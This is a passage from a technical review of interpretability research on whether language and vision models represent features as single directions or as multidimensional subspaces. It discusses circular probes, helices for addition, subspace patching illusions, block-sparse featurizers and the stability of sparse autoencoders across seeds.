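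To find the circle, the researchers took the activations at the token for the day and kept their five leading principal components. They then fitted a linear map $P$, which they call a circular probe, that sends day number $\alpha$ as close as possible to the point $c(\alpha)=(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\,\sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7})$. The intervention moves the activation to the point for a different day $\alpha'$ and sets everything else to its average $\bar x$ over all the prompts:

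$$x^*=\bar x+W^\top P^+\bigl(c(\alpha')-PW\bar x\bigr)$$

Here $W$ extracts the five components, and $P^+$, the pseudoinverse of $P$, turns a position on the circle back into an activation. The formula uses only the label of the new day, not an activation from another prompt. Engels and colleagues replace the rest of the activation with its average because copies of the original day may exist elsewhere in it, which could shift the answer back toward that day.

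In the early layers, intervening on the circle changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a prompt with the new day. It usually had a larger effect than copying the five principal components, but that comparison is biased in the circle's favor because the five-component patch left any other copies of the original day in place. The effects faded after layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

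The comparison with copying the entire activation is more informative. Suppose the ring were only a projection of seven perpendicular day features, and each answer's logit rose in proportion to one of them. Moving the activation around the ring would then have, on average over pairs of days, only a third of the effect of copying the entire activation. An effect close to the full one therefore suggests that most of what the model uses lies in the ring's plane.

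The researchers also moved the activation to points throughout a disc with twice the circle's radius and recorded which day Mistral ranked first at each point. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. This rules out a single line, but it doesn't show that the plane is one feature. Suppose later layers compared the activation with seven directions in the plane, one per day. The day whose direction was closest in angle would rank first at any distance from the centre, so the answer would again depend on the angle.

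These patches also don't show how the model adds. They change the day or month at the point where the model reads it, before the model combines it with the number to be added. The patches are therefore compatible with *Arithmetic in the Wild*, since the model could use the ring to identify the starting month even if it uses other features to do the addition.

Engels and colleagues repeated the weekday test with the plane they had found by clustering SAE atoms from Mistral's layer 8. At that layer, a probe fitted within the SAE plane gave an average logit difference of $-2.01$, against $-2.58$ for the ordinary circular probe. More negative values mean a stronger preference for the new answer. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE probe gave $-2.32$, while the ordinary probe had no effect ($0.029$). They suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a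 more robust one. The amount of data could also explain the difference, because the SAE learned from a large body of text and the ordinary probe from a few dozen nearly identical prompts.

### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. They model the activation for a number $a$ as a fitted matrix times the list

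$$a,\ \ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, where $a$ is the height and the cosine and sine give the position around the axis. They call the version with four periods a generalised helix.

To test it, they gave GPT-J one addition problem and patched in the activation for a number from another problem, or an approximation of that activation. The table shows how much each patch raised the logit of the other problem's answer, at the layer where that patch worked best. The PCA patch uses as many dimensions as the helix has terms.

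| Task | Whole activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5\,a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the whole activation, and removing its dimensions hurts the model about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order has no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. PCA does better on three of the other tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that numbers may have structure that the helix does not capture.

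They propose that the models add by rotation, as if turning the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, the feed-forward layers (MLPs) from 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and later ones turn it into an answer. The building step might use an identity such as

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

If so, the cosine of the answer depends on both the cosine and the sine of each input, so the model needs each plane as a whole. It doesn't need the helix as one unit, because the part for each period can rotate separately. The sine for $T=2$ is zero for every whole number, so one direction is enough to represent whether a number is odd or even. On this account, the helix consists of a line for size, a direction for odd and even, and three planes.

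However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric step. They examined the roughly 1% of GPT-J's neurons that matter most for addition, and modelled each neuron's input as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with these fits kept about 75% of the performance. Each neuron takes one weighted sum of the activation, so it reads a single direction, and different neurons read the same plane at different angles. At this level, the neurons together read several directions, and the plane is a compact description of where those directions lie. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite Nikankin and co-authors, who argue that models do arithmetic with a collection of neuron-level rules of thumb instead of one algorithm.

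### Counting characters

The best evidence that a computation can need more than one dimension comes from how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues first showed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace that represents this count. Removing the subspace sharply raised the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. They then took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Making this replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

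To decide when a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count $i$ with the line width $k$, which it infers from earlier lines. An attention head compares two vectors by transforming each one linearly and taking their dot product. If the count and the width were each a single number along a line, the result would be essentially their product, which keeps growing as the count grows and has no peak near the end of the line. If they are angles $\varphi_i$ and $\varphi_k$ on a circle, the head can rotate one by a fixed amount $\delta$ and compute

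$$\cos(\varphi_i+\delta-\varphi_k)$$

which is largest when the count is a set distance short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar on the real, more twisted curves. Before the heads' transformation, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width.

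A single head of this kind is imprecise (one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining), so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Together, these outputs trace a curve in two dimensions.

Even this head can be described in terms of directions, as a long list of pairs such as "the current count is 35–50" with "the previous line had 40–60 characters". This works because the dot product of two sums is the sum of the dot products of each pair of their parts. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two accounts as equivalent, but the geometric one is much shorter and explains why the same head works for any line width.

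Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so the final decision to break the line needs only one direction. On real text, this boundary ranks a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

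A model can also get better at counting without its activations fitting a helix much more closely. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a model for line breaking. Ordinary training on the task barely improved the fit to an idealised helix ($R^2$ rose from 0.69 to 0.73) and left an average error of 4.6 characters. Training the activations to follow the helix raised $R^2$ to 0.93 but left an average error of 7.3 characters. In the same paper, patching 1,024 directions from the helix-trained model recovered only about 68% of its improvement over the original model, so the change involved far more than a few dimensions.

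### Steering from one value to the next

Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activations in Llama 3.1 8B for each value of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and then moved an activation step by step from one average to the next. The probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly, including when the model named a colour from its numerical code or described a temperature in words.

The result shows that the model uses these differences, but it is weak evidence on whether the concept is one unit. Turning down a "Wednesday" direction while turning up a "Thursday" direction would follow the same straight path between the two averages. A harder test would check whether the midpoint between the averages for two distant temperatures makes the model describe the temperature halfway between them, when neither endpoint would.

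Bhalla and colleagues also use the geometry to explain why steering with a single SAE atom is often unreliable. If an atom covers only one stretch of a curve, increasing its coefficient pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

### Subspaces found without labels

All of these experiments start from a concept that somebody chose. Huang and Hahn used NDM to divide the activation space of GPT-2 small into subspaces without choosing concepts first. They tested the subspaces on two tasks for which other researchers had already traced the model's inner workings. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

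Each of Huang and Hahn's five tests changes one piece of information, patches one subspace at a time and checks whether the effect is concentrated in a few subspaces. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all of it. They regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. A subspace could have most of the effect just because it is large or its activations vary a lot, so they also divide each effect by the subspace's dimension or by its variance.

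The strongest baseline groups SAE atoms into clusters using the method Engels and colleagues proposed, then turns the clusters into orthogonal subspaces. Each cell below gives the NDM score followed by the baseline's.

| Information changed | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.67 |
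| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| The repeated name itself | 0.50 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.54 |
| Starting year | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.61 |

The overall average is 0.71 for NDM and 0.56 for the baseline. Most of this lead comes from the adjusted scores. On raw effects, the averages are 0.69 and 0.68, and the baseline is clearly ahead on two of the five tests. The adjustments are reasonable, but the size of the advantage depends on the choice of measure. Huang and Hahn also used these same tests to pick the best settings for each method.

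In the starting-year test, NDM produced 13 subspaces at layer 9. Patching one of them, with 64 dimensions, lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while patching the next most important lowered it by 5.4. This is a large effect for a method that does not use the task to find subspaces. It does not show that the model needs all 64 dimensions, because NDM began with blocks of 32 dimensions and could only merge them. Makelov and colleagues found a single direction that carries the position of the repeated name, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's mechanism. An NDM subspace may capture such a direction well but still be larger than the smallest unit the model uses.

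Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, which have roughly two billion parameters each. The prompts state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask which prize he won, so the model can either copy the false statement or rely on what it learned in training. Qwen copied about 60% of the time. Swapping in activations from prompts about an invented person removes the learned knowledge, and doing this in a single 256-dimensional subspace made Qwen copy every time. Swaps in that subspace had no effect when they removed only the copied information, and a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. Some Gemma subspaces were similarly specialised. Huang and Hahn interpret these results cautiously because nobody has traced the mechanism behind this task in detail.

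### When a patch creates its own effect

Makelov and colleagues raised the main objection to subspace patching, which is that a patch can change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use for the task. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is $-1$ on the original prompt and $+1$ on the other, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation turns $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$, which doesn't change the answer.

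Suppose a researcher now patches only the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$ and gives $(0,1)$. The dormant second coordinate becomes 1, a value it has on neither prompt. The answer changes, so the researcher could conclude that $v$ represents the difference between the prompts.

Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP hidden layers that appeared to control the Mary-and-John task, even though the layer plays a negligible part in it. The direction scored 46.7% on their measure of how far the model's preference moved, while the whole layer scored $-8\%$. MLP hidden layers leave plenty of room for this illusion. GPT-2 small compresses each one from 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues also prove that planes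 and larger subspaces can produce the same illusion, so making the unit bigger does not avoid it.

Makelov and colleagues point out that the same algebra can be read another way, by using $v$ and the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ as axes in the example. Both directions then distinguish the prompts and affect the answer, but their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs by design. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) mention in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and co-authors dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation.

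Tanyel and Ayvaz's analysis does not require choosing between the two readings. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In the example, the two directions contribute $+1$ and $-1$, and the total is zero. Parts often exceed the whole with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it produces the desired answer. On one published benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation.

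DAS is usually trained to increase the effect as much as possible, which favors parts of the activation whose effects the rest would normally cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the effect beyond that level disappeared. This matters when comparing lines with planes, because training can use more directions in a plane, so a trained plane can score higher than a trained line even if the feature is one-dimensional.

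This problem is less likely to affect the weekday experiments. Engels and colleagues trained their probe to predict the positions of the days, not to change the model's answer, and patching the circle had an effect close to that of patching the whole activation. They also worked on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. On the odd-or-even task, however, patching the number helix had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (1.11 versus 0.98), so part of the helix's effect may come from the patch itself.

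Huang and Hahn reply on similar grounds. NDM is trained to find subspaces that are as independent as possible, without using their effect on the output. In the example, the coordinates along $v$ and its perpendicular determine each other, so NDM would keep the original axes instead. Huang and Hahn also patched the residual stream and checked many subspaces by looking at which inputs produced similar activations. The first argument is convincing for training, but their choice of settings depended on patching results, since they selected the version of NDM whose effects were most concentrated.

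### Separate features with overlapping effects

A feature that the model uses may still be hard to change on its own. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most SAE features tracked only one concept, which suggests one could adjust each concept separately.

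Steering gave a different result. Mueller and colleagues chose the most influential feature for each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its usual maximum. Probes at the last layer showed that the intended value became more likely, but the probabilities of many unrelated values also rose or fell. The researchers divided the change in the intended value by the total change in all values of the other concepts. When the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, this ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.33. Each case had seven to nine unrelated values, so a typical one changed a little under half as much as the intended one. Setting a feature this high takes activations well outside their normal range, which may explain some of the spillover.

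They also steered two features at once and found that the combined effect nearly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. They interpret this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces. But if the probes respond roughly linearly, the effects would add even if the two features pointed the same way, so the test can't establish that the subspaces don't overlap.

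The main lesson for choosing between directions and subspaces is that statistical independence does not guarantee separate control. Even if ISA or NDM found perfectly independent subspaces, steering one might still disturb concepts stored in another, because later layers can combine them. Mueller and colleagues suspect that single features steer poorly partly because the concepts have more than one dimension. A probe needed at least ten SAE features per concept before its performance leveled off. They did not test whether steering whole subspaces would disturb other concepts less.

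## Evidence from vision models

Parts of this question are easier to study with images, because a researcher can turn a curve by one degree or move a light source and see how a representation changes with a property whose geometry is known. Vision researchers also used ISA to learn features long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

### Subspaces learned from photographs

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, applied ISA to ordinary photographs. The image is a vector $x$ of pixel values, and a linear filter $w_i$ turns it into one number, $s_i=w_i\cdot x$. Earlier work had made the outputs of single filters as independent as possible. That produced small striped filters, each tuned to one orientation and one position, much like the "simple cells" of the visual cortex. Hyvärinen and Hoyer put the filters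 into groups and took the length of each group's output as its response:

$$u_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i^2}$$

Here $S_j$ is the set of filters in group $j$. They then made these lengths as independent of each other as possible, but let the filters within a group depend on each other.

Suppose a group has two filters with the same stripes, but one is shifted by a quarter of a stripe period. A striped pattern of contrast $r$ and phase $\varphi$ produces the outputs $r\cos\varphi$ and $r\sin\varphi$. Each filter outputs zero at some phases, but the length of the output vector is always $r$, so sliding the pattern sideways doesn't change the group's response. "Complex cells" in the visual cortex behave similarly, and Hyvärinen and Hoyer obtained features of this kind from the statistics of images alone.

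Such a pair is also a good candidate for a unit in the statistical sense. If all phases are equally common, rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of the two outputs, so the plane is ISA-irreducible unless that distribution is Gaussian.

However, the researchers chose the number of filters in each group instead of inferring it from the data. The model also assumes that each subspace is symmetric. As Hyvärinen and Köster (2006) explain in *FastISA*, the probability of a subspace's coordinates depends only on their distance from zero, so all positions at the same distance are equally likely. The model therefore can't distinguish a ring from a few isolated points on that ring. It can learn useful invariant features, but this doesn't establish whether the data needed planes.

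Finding the subspaces was hard too, even when theory guarantees a unique answer. Hyvärinen and Köster mixed ten artificial sources of four dimensions each and tried to recover them. From random starting points, their algorithm always stopped at a local optimum. When they started it close to the correct answer, it found that answer in 6 of 15 trials. They suspected that the cause was the model more than the algorithm, since Hyvärinen and Hoyer had encountered the same problem.

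### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that classifies photographs. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b, one of its early layers. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a preferred orientation, and its response falls off on either side in a roughly Gaussian shape. In the neuron they examined most closely, curves about 45° away from the preferred orientation brought the input to the ReLU close to zero, and larger differences made it negative. Colour and brightness had little effect on the response.

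A neuron is a single direction in activation space, so these ten neurons are good evidence for one-dimensional units. *Curve Circuits* (2021) strengthens the case by working out from the network's weights how the neurons detect curves, then using the same ideas to hand-build artificial neurons whose responses are close to those of the real ones.

However, none of the ten neurons responds strongly to curves at certain orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on part of the same layer. Some of its features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations. The SAE also split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into two features that each respond to one of them. A leftover feature still responded to both, but it weakened as the sparsity penalty increased.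 Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey.

The number of curve detectors therefore depends on the method, which is awkward if each detector is supposed to be a separate unit in the network. Orientation varies continuously, and *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) already treats it as a "tuning dimension" of the curve neurons, a path through activation space that corresponds to a change in one property of the image.

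In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a dictionary in which each feature has 32 parts, one for each of 16 rotations of the image and their mirror images. The encoder sees only the original image. Comparing the parts shows how a feature changes as the image turns. Curve features returned to their starting point after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn. Gorton also mentioned evidence that the curve features form a manifold.

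### One block for all orientations

Fel and colleagues found that manifold in a single unit. They trained their Grassmannian BSF, the block-sparse model with perpendicular axes inside each block, on InceptionV1 with 16 dimensions per block. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation.

To see how the block represents orientation, they rotated a synthetic curve through 360° and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ at each angle $\theta$. A full turn brings the curve back to where it began, so $m(\theta)$ is a closed loop, and one can write it as a sum of harmonics:

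$$m(\theta)=\bar m+\sum_{\omega=1,2,\dots}\bigl(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\bigr)$$

The vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ usually span a plane. In that plane, harmonic $\omega$ goes around a loop $\omega$ times as the curve rotates through 360°. The first harmonic therefore distinguishes all orientations, while the second repeats every 180° and the third every 120°. These three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively.

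Any closed loop can be described this way, so Fel and colleagues checked that the higher harmonics were not just noise. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total energy, and ran the result through the same block.

| Share of variance | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
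| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus matched noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second and third harmonics are real, since they are hundreds of times stronger than noise would make them and are already present in the network's raw response. But the control does not cover the most obvious alternative, a set of separate curve detectors. Suppose a neuron's response is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 20°, so that it barely responds 45° from its preferred orientation. Its first four harmonics account for 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of its variance, whatever that orientation is. A population of such neurons has the same shares, which are very close to those of the raw response in the table.

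The harmonics therefore fit two descriptions of the same activations: a continuous manifold that the neurons sample, or a set of bump-shaped detectors that together trace one out.

The statistical criteria from earlier sections conflict here too. If each image contains one curve, its angle fixes every harmonic at once, so ISA would keep all of their planes together in one unit of six or more dimensions. The result of the mixture test could depend on which subspace is tested. In the plane of the first harmonic, the curves form a ring, which passes as irreducible. A neuron that responds only within 45° of its preferred orientation, however, is exactly zero for three quarters of all orientations, which satisfies the strict definition of a mixture. If the coordinates of the ten neurons survive in the full block, the test would therefore split off the neurons one at a time.

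An intervention might show which description matches the computation, but the InceptionV1 analysis is purely statistical. For now, the block is the shorter description, and *Curve Circuits* better explains how the network gets from pixels to curves.

### The cost of describing an activation

Fel and colleagues also trained their models on DINOv3, a recent vision model that learns from images without labels. Nobody knows DINOv3's true features, so they compared blocks with single directions by description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. Reconstruction error doesn't work for this comparison because it falls whenever their models get more blocks, more active blocks or wider blocks.

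To choose the accuracy for the main comparison, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and fed them to probes trained on the original activations. Image classification and region labelling hardly suffered until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the original variance, while depth estimation needed about 90%. The main comparison therefore allows 20% of the variance to go unexplained.

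With $G$ blocks, of which $k$ are active, the total cost per activation is

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(z)+L(r)+\frac1N L(D)$$

The first term is the description length of the list of active blocks. $L(z)$ is the description length of the coordinates inside those blocks, and $L(r)$ is that of the correction for reconstruction error. The last term is the description length of the dictionary, divided across the $N$ activations that share it.

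Grouping atoms into blocks can make it much shorter to list which units are active. Specifying which 64 of 32,768 atoms are active takes about 664 bits. If the same atoms are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, specifying 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. Blocks are less flexible, however, because each active block includes all four coordinates even when fewer would be enough to represent the activation.

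For the Grassmannian BSF, blocks gave a shorter description than single directions at every dictionary size and every number of active blocks. The best block width was between two and four, and it shrank as the dictionary grew. The Vanilla BSF did best at widths of one, two or three, so single directions were sometimes better than blocks. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid of sizes is coarse, and they trust the overall trend more than any particular width.

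A more important limitation of the comparison is that each plotted curve varies the width of the blocks while keeping $G$ and $k$ fixed. Listing the active blocks therefore takes the same number of bits at every width, so the curves don't reflect the 500-bit saving above.

Wider blocks do better on those curves mainly because they leave a smaller residual, and an SAE with more active atoms would do the same. A stricter test would compare the best SAE of any size with the best block model of any size.

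Description length also does not show whether a block holds one feature or several. The number of bits needed to encode the coordinates depends only on their variances, so a ring takes as many bits as two independent lines with the same variances. Putting separate features in one block can even shorten the description. With 8,192 blocks, listing a sixteenth active block takes about nine more bits, and these bits are saved if two unrelated features that are often active at the same time share a block.

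### How many dimensions a block uses

A block with room for 16 dimensions may use only a few of them. Fel and colleagues measure this with the stable rank. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of a block's coordinates along its principal axes. The stable rank of the coordinates is

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_b}{\lambda_1}$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and $b$ if the variance is the same along all $b$ axes. A block with variances 4, 2, 1 and 1 varies in four dimensions but has a stable rank of $8/4=2$.

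The paper refers to the stable rank of the code in one place and of its covariance in another. The covariance version is lower because it squares each variance first. The paper's appendix also reports the participation ratio and the effective rank. The table applies all these measures to the four-dimensional example and to the InceptionV1 curve block, assuming that each harmonic splits its variance equally between two directions and that the fifth harmonic accounts for the variance remaining after the first four.

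| Measure | Variances 4, 2, 1, 1 | Curve block |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the coordinates, $\sum\lambda_i/\lambda_1$ | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Stable rank of the covariance, $\sum\lambda_i^2/\lambda_1^2$ | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$ | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares | 3.4 | 6.5 |

The curve block shows that these numbers are only loosely related to a feature's dimension. One angle is enough to describe a position on the loop, but the loop passes through at least eight dimensions and the stable rank is about three.

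In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near three even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. Fel and colleagues conclude that the model's features are roughly three-dimensional on average. The effective rank of 16-dimensional blocks was higher for the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions, at about 60% to 66% of the maximum, or around ten dimensions. For the Group Lasso version it was about 17%, or fewer than three dimensions. A typical block seems to have a few strong directions and, in the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions, many weaker ones. It is unclear whether the weaker directions belong to the feature.

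Much of the dimensionality measured in these blocks may not reflect the features themselves. The Vanilla and Grassmannian versions are trained only to reduce reconstruction error, so training favors blocks that use spare dimensions for anything that lowers it. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic tests, feature groups used spare dimensions this way even when the true feature was a line. A useful control for the DINOv3 result would be to measure the stable rank of blocks trained on artificial data in which every feature is a line.

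### Classes, lighting and generated images

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the blocks correspond to anything recognisable. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they looked for the single block or SAE atom that best detected it. Blocks scored higher than atoms at every sparsity level, and wider blocks had a larger advantage.

But each detector was a single direction within a block, chosen using the class labels to fit the class best, and each patch was scored by how far it lay along that direction. An SAE atom has only one direction, so it could not be fitted to the class in this way. The result is useful because it shows that a block's subspace often contains a good direction for the class, but a fair test of the subspace as a unit would also fit a combination of SAE atoms, using as many atoms as the block has dimensions.

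The blocks also produced smoother maps of where a concept is present in an image. With 64 active units, four-dimensional blocks gave maps about five times smoother than single atoms did. This is partly because the length of the block is used to measure presence. As with the complex cells, that length can stay constant while the position inside the block changes, whereas separate atoms would switch on and off.

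In an experiment where the true lighting was known, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a virtual sun around and above them, then ranked the DINOv3 blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve models, so they do not depend on a particular shape. The length of the sunlight block followed the true luminance at every height of the sun.

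This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence that it needs several dimensions to do so. Luminance is a single number, as is the length of a block. Fel and colleagues say an SAE would split the same information into many directions, but they report no SAE result for these renderings.

Controlled images also make decoding easy. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) tested twelve vision models on nine colours and compared three standard ways of arranging colours in space. Linear decoding recovered the coordinates of all three almost perfectly, with a best $R^2$ of 0.98 to 0.99, so it could not show which arrangement a model uses. Because only colour varied, any representation that responded to the images would contain the information. The renderings varied in objects as well as sunlight, but the same caution applies to inferring a geometry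 from them.

Steering is the only test here that changes what a model does. Fel and colleagues trained 16-dimensional blocks on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and ran four steps of image generation while holding the "pretzel" block at a chosen value. Different values gave pretzels with different twists and knots. For other concepts, they fitted a flexible grid to the values a block normally takes and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar hats or cups of coffee.

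The pictures show that position within a block affects the output. Fel and colleagues give no scores for image quality or control, and they infer, rather than measure, that the steered activations stay in the normal range. The pictures also don't include a comparison between a learned block and 16 SAE atoms chosen for the same concept. Within one hat block, the brim, the crown and the direction the hat faces all change, and those could easily be separate features.

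### The claim that most visual concepts are multidimensional

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. They base this on the average stable rank of 32,000 DINOv3 blocks, but say they wouldn't call it a final answer.

Their opening example is a tree, which can be small or enormous, green or bare, a birch or a pine. A concept like "tree" can have many dimensions in this everyday sense even if every statistical unit is a line. For example, a tree's height and the colour of its leaves might vary independently along separate directions, and would then be two statistical units among images of trees.

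The same problem affects the stable rank. If a block contains two unrelated features that are active on the same patches, with independent strengths and equal variances, its stable rank is 2, the same as for a ring. A stable rank above 1 shows that the block's activity does not lie along one line, which is necessary but not sufficient for a multidimensional unit.

To test whether a block is irreducible, one could take the patches on which it is active, find the change of axes that makes its coordinates as independent as possible, and measure how much dependence remains. Shuffling each coordinate separately across patches would provide a baseline, since it destroys any dependence but keeps the individual distributions. If the real block is no more dependent than the shuffled one, it splits into smaller parts. The separability index of Engels and colleagues does something similar for two dimensions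 at a time, but this test would have to cover the whole block.

Features that share a block but are active at different times, like the three dog breeds, would still look like one unit. The mixture index is meant to detect them. The curve detectors show why this index, too, should cover the whole block and not just the plane with the clearest ring.

Fel and colleagues run neither test on their blocks, and nobody else appears to have published either one for a vision model. Both tests could be run on the existing blocks. Even a clear result would only show whether the blocks are statistical units. To find out whether later layers use a block as a whole, researchers would need to change one part of it while leaving the rest alone.

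## Comparisons of stability and practical use

Testing units by retraining takes fewer resources than testing them by intervention. If the data determine a unit, two runs of the same tool on the same activations should both find it, even when they start from different random weights. Several teams have trained SAEs that differ only in their seed, the number that sets the starting weights, to see how many atoms recur.

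When SAEs trained with different seeds learn different units, the cause may be too little data or imperfect training, so the disagreement does not prove that the data fail to determine the units. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it and one trained on all of it approach the same atoms. The proof assumes that both SAEs have the same objective, that the samples represent the data well, that training gets close to the best solution, and that this solution is unique apart from the order of its atoms. Only the last assumption is about identifiability, and runs may disagree because one of the others fails.

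### Retraining with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the atoms of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of atoms were shared, and 30% were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B.

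Adding more seeds helped only slowly. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical one matched nothing in the other eight. Many unmatched atoms had good automatic labels, so a single run probably misses features that a person would find meaningful.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They average the cosine similarity over all matched pairs and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M. The two results are compatible, since an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, which agreed more in Paulo and Belrose's tests, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Agreement depended heavily on how often an atom was active, averaging 0.51 for the rarest group of atoms and 0.96 for the most common.

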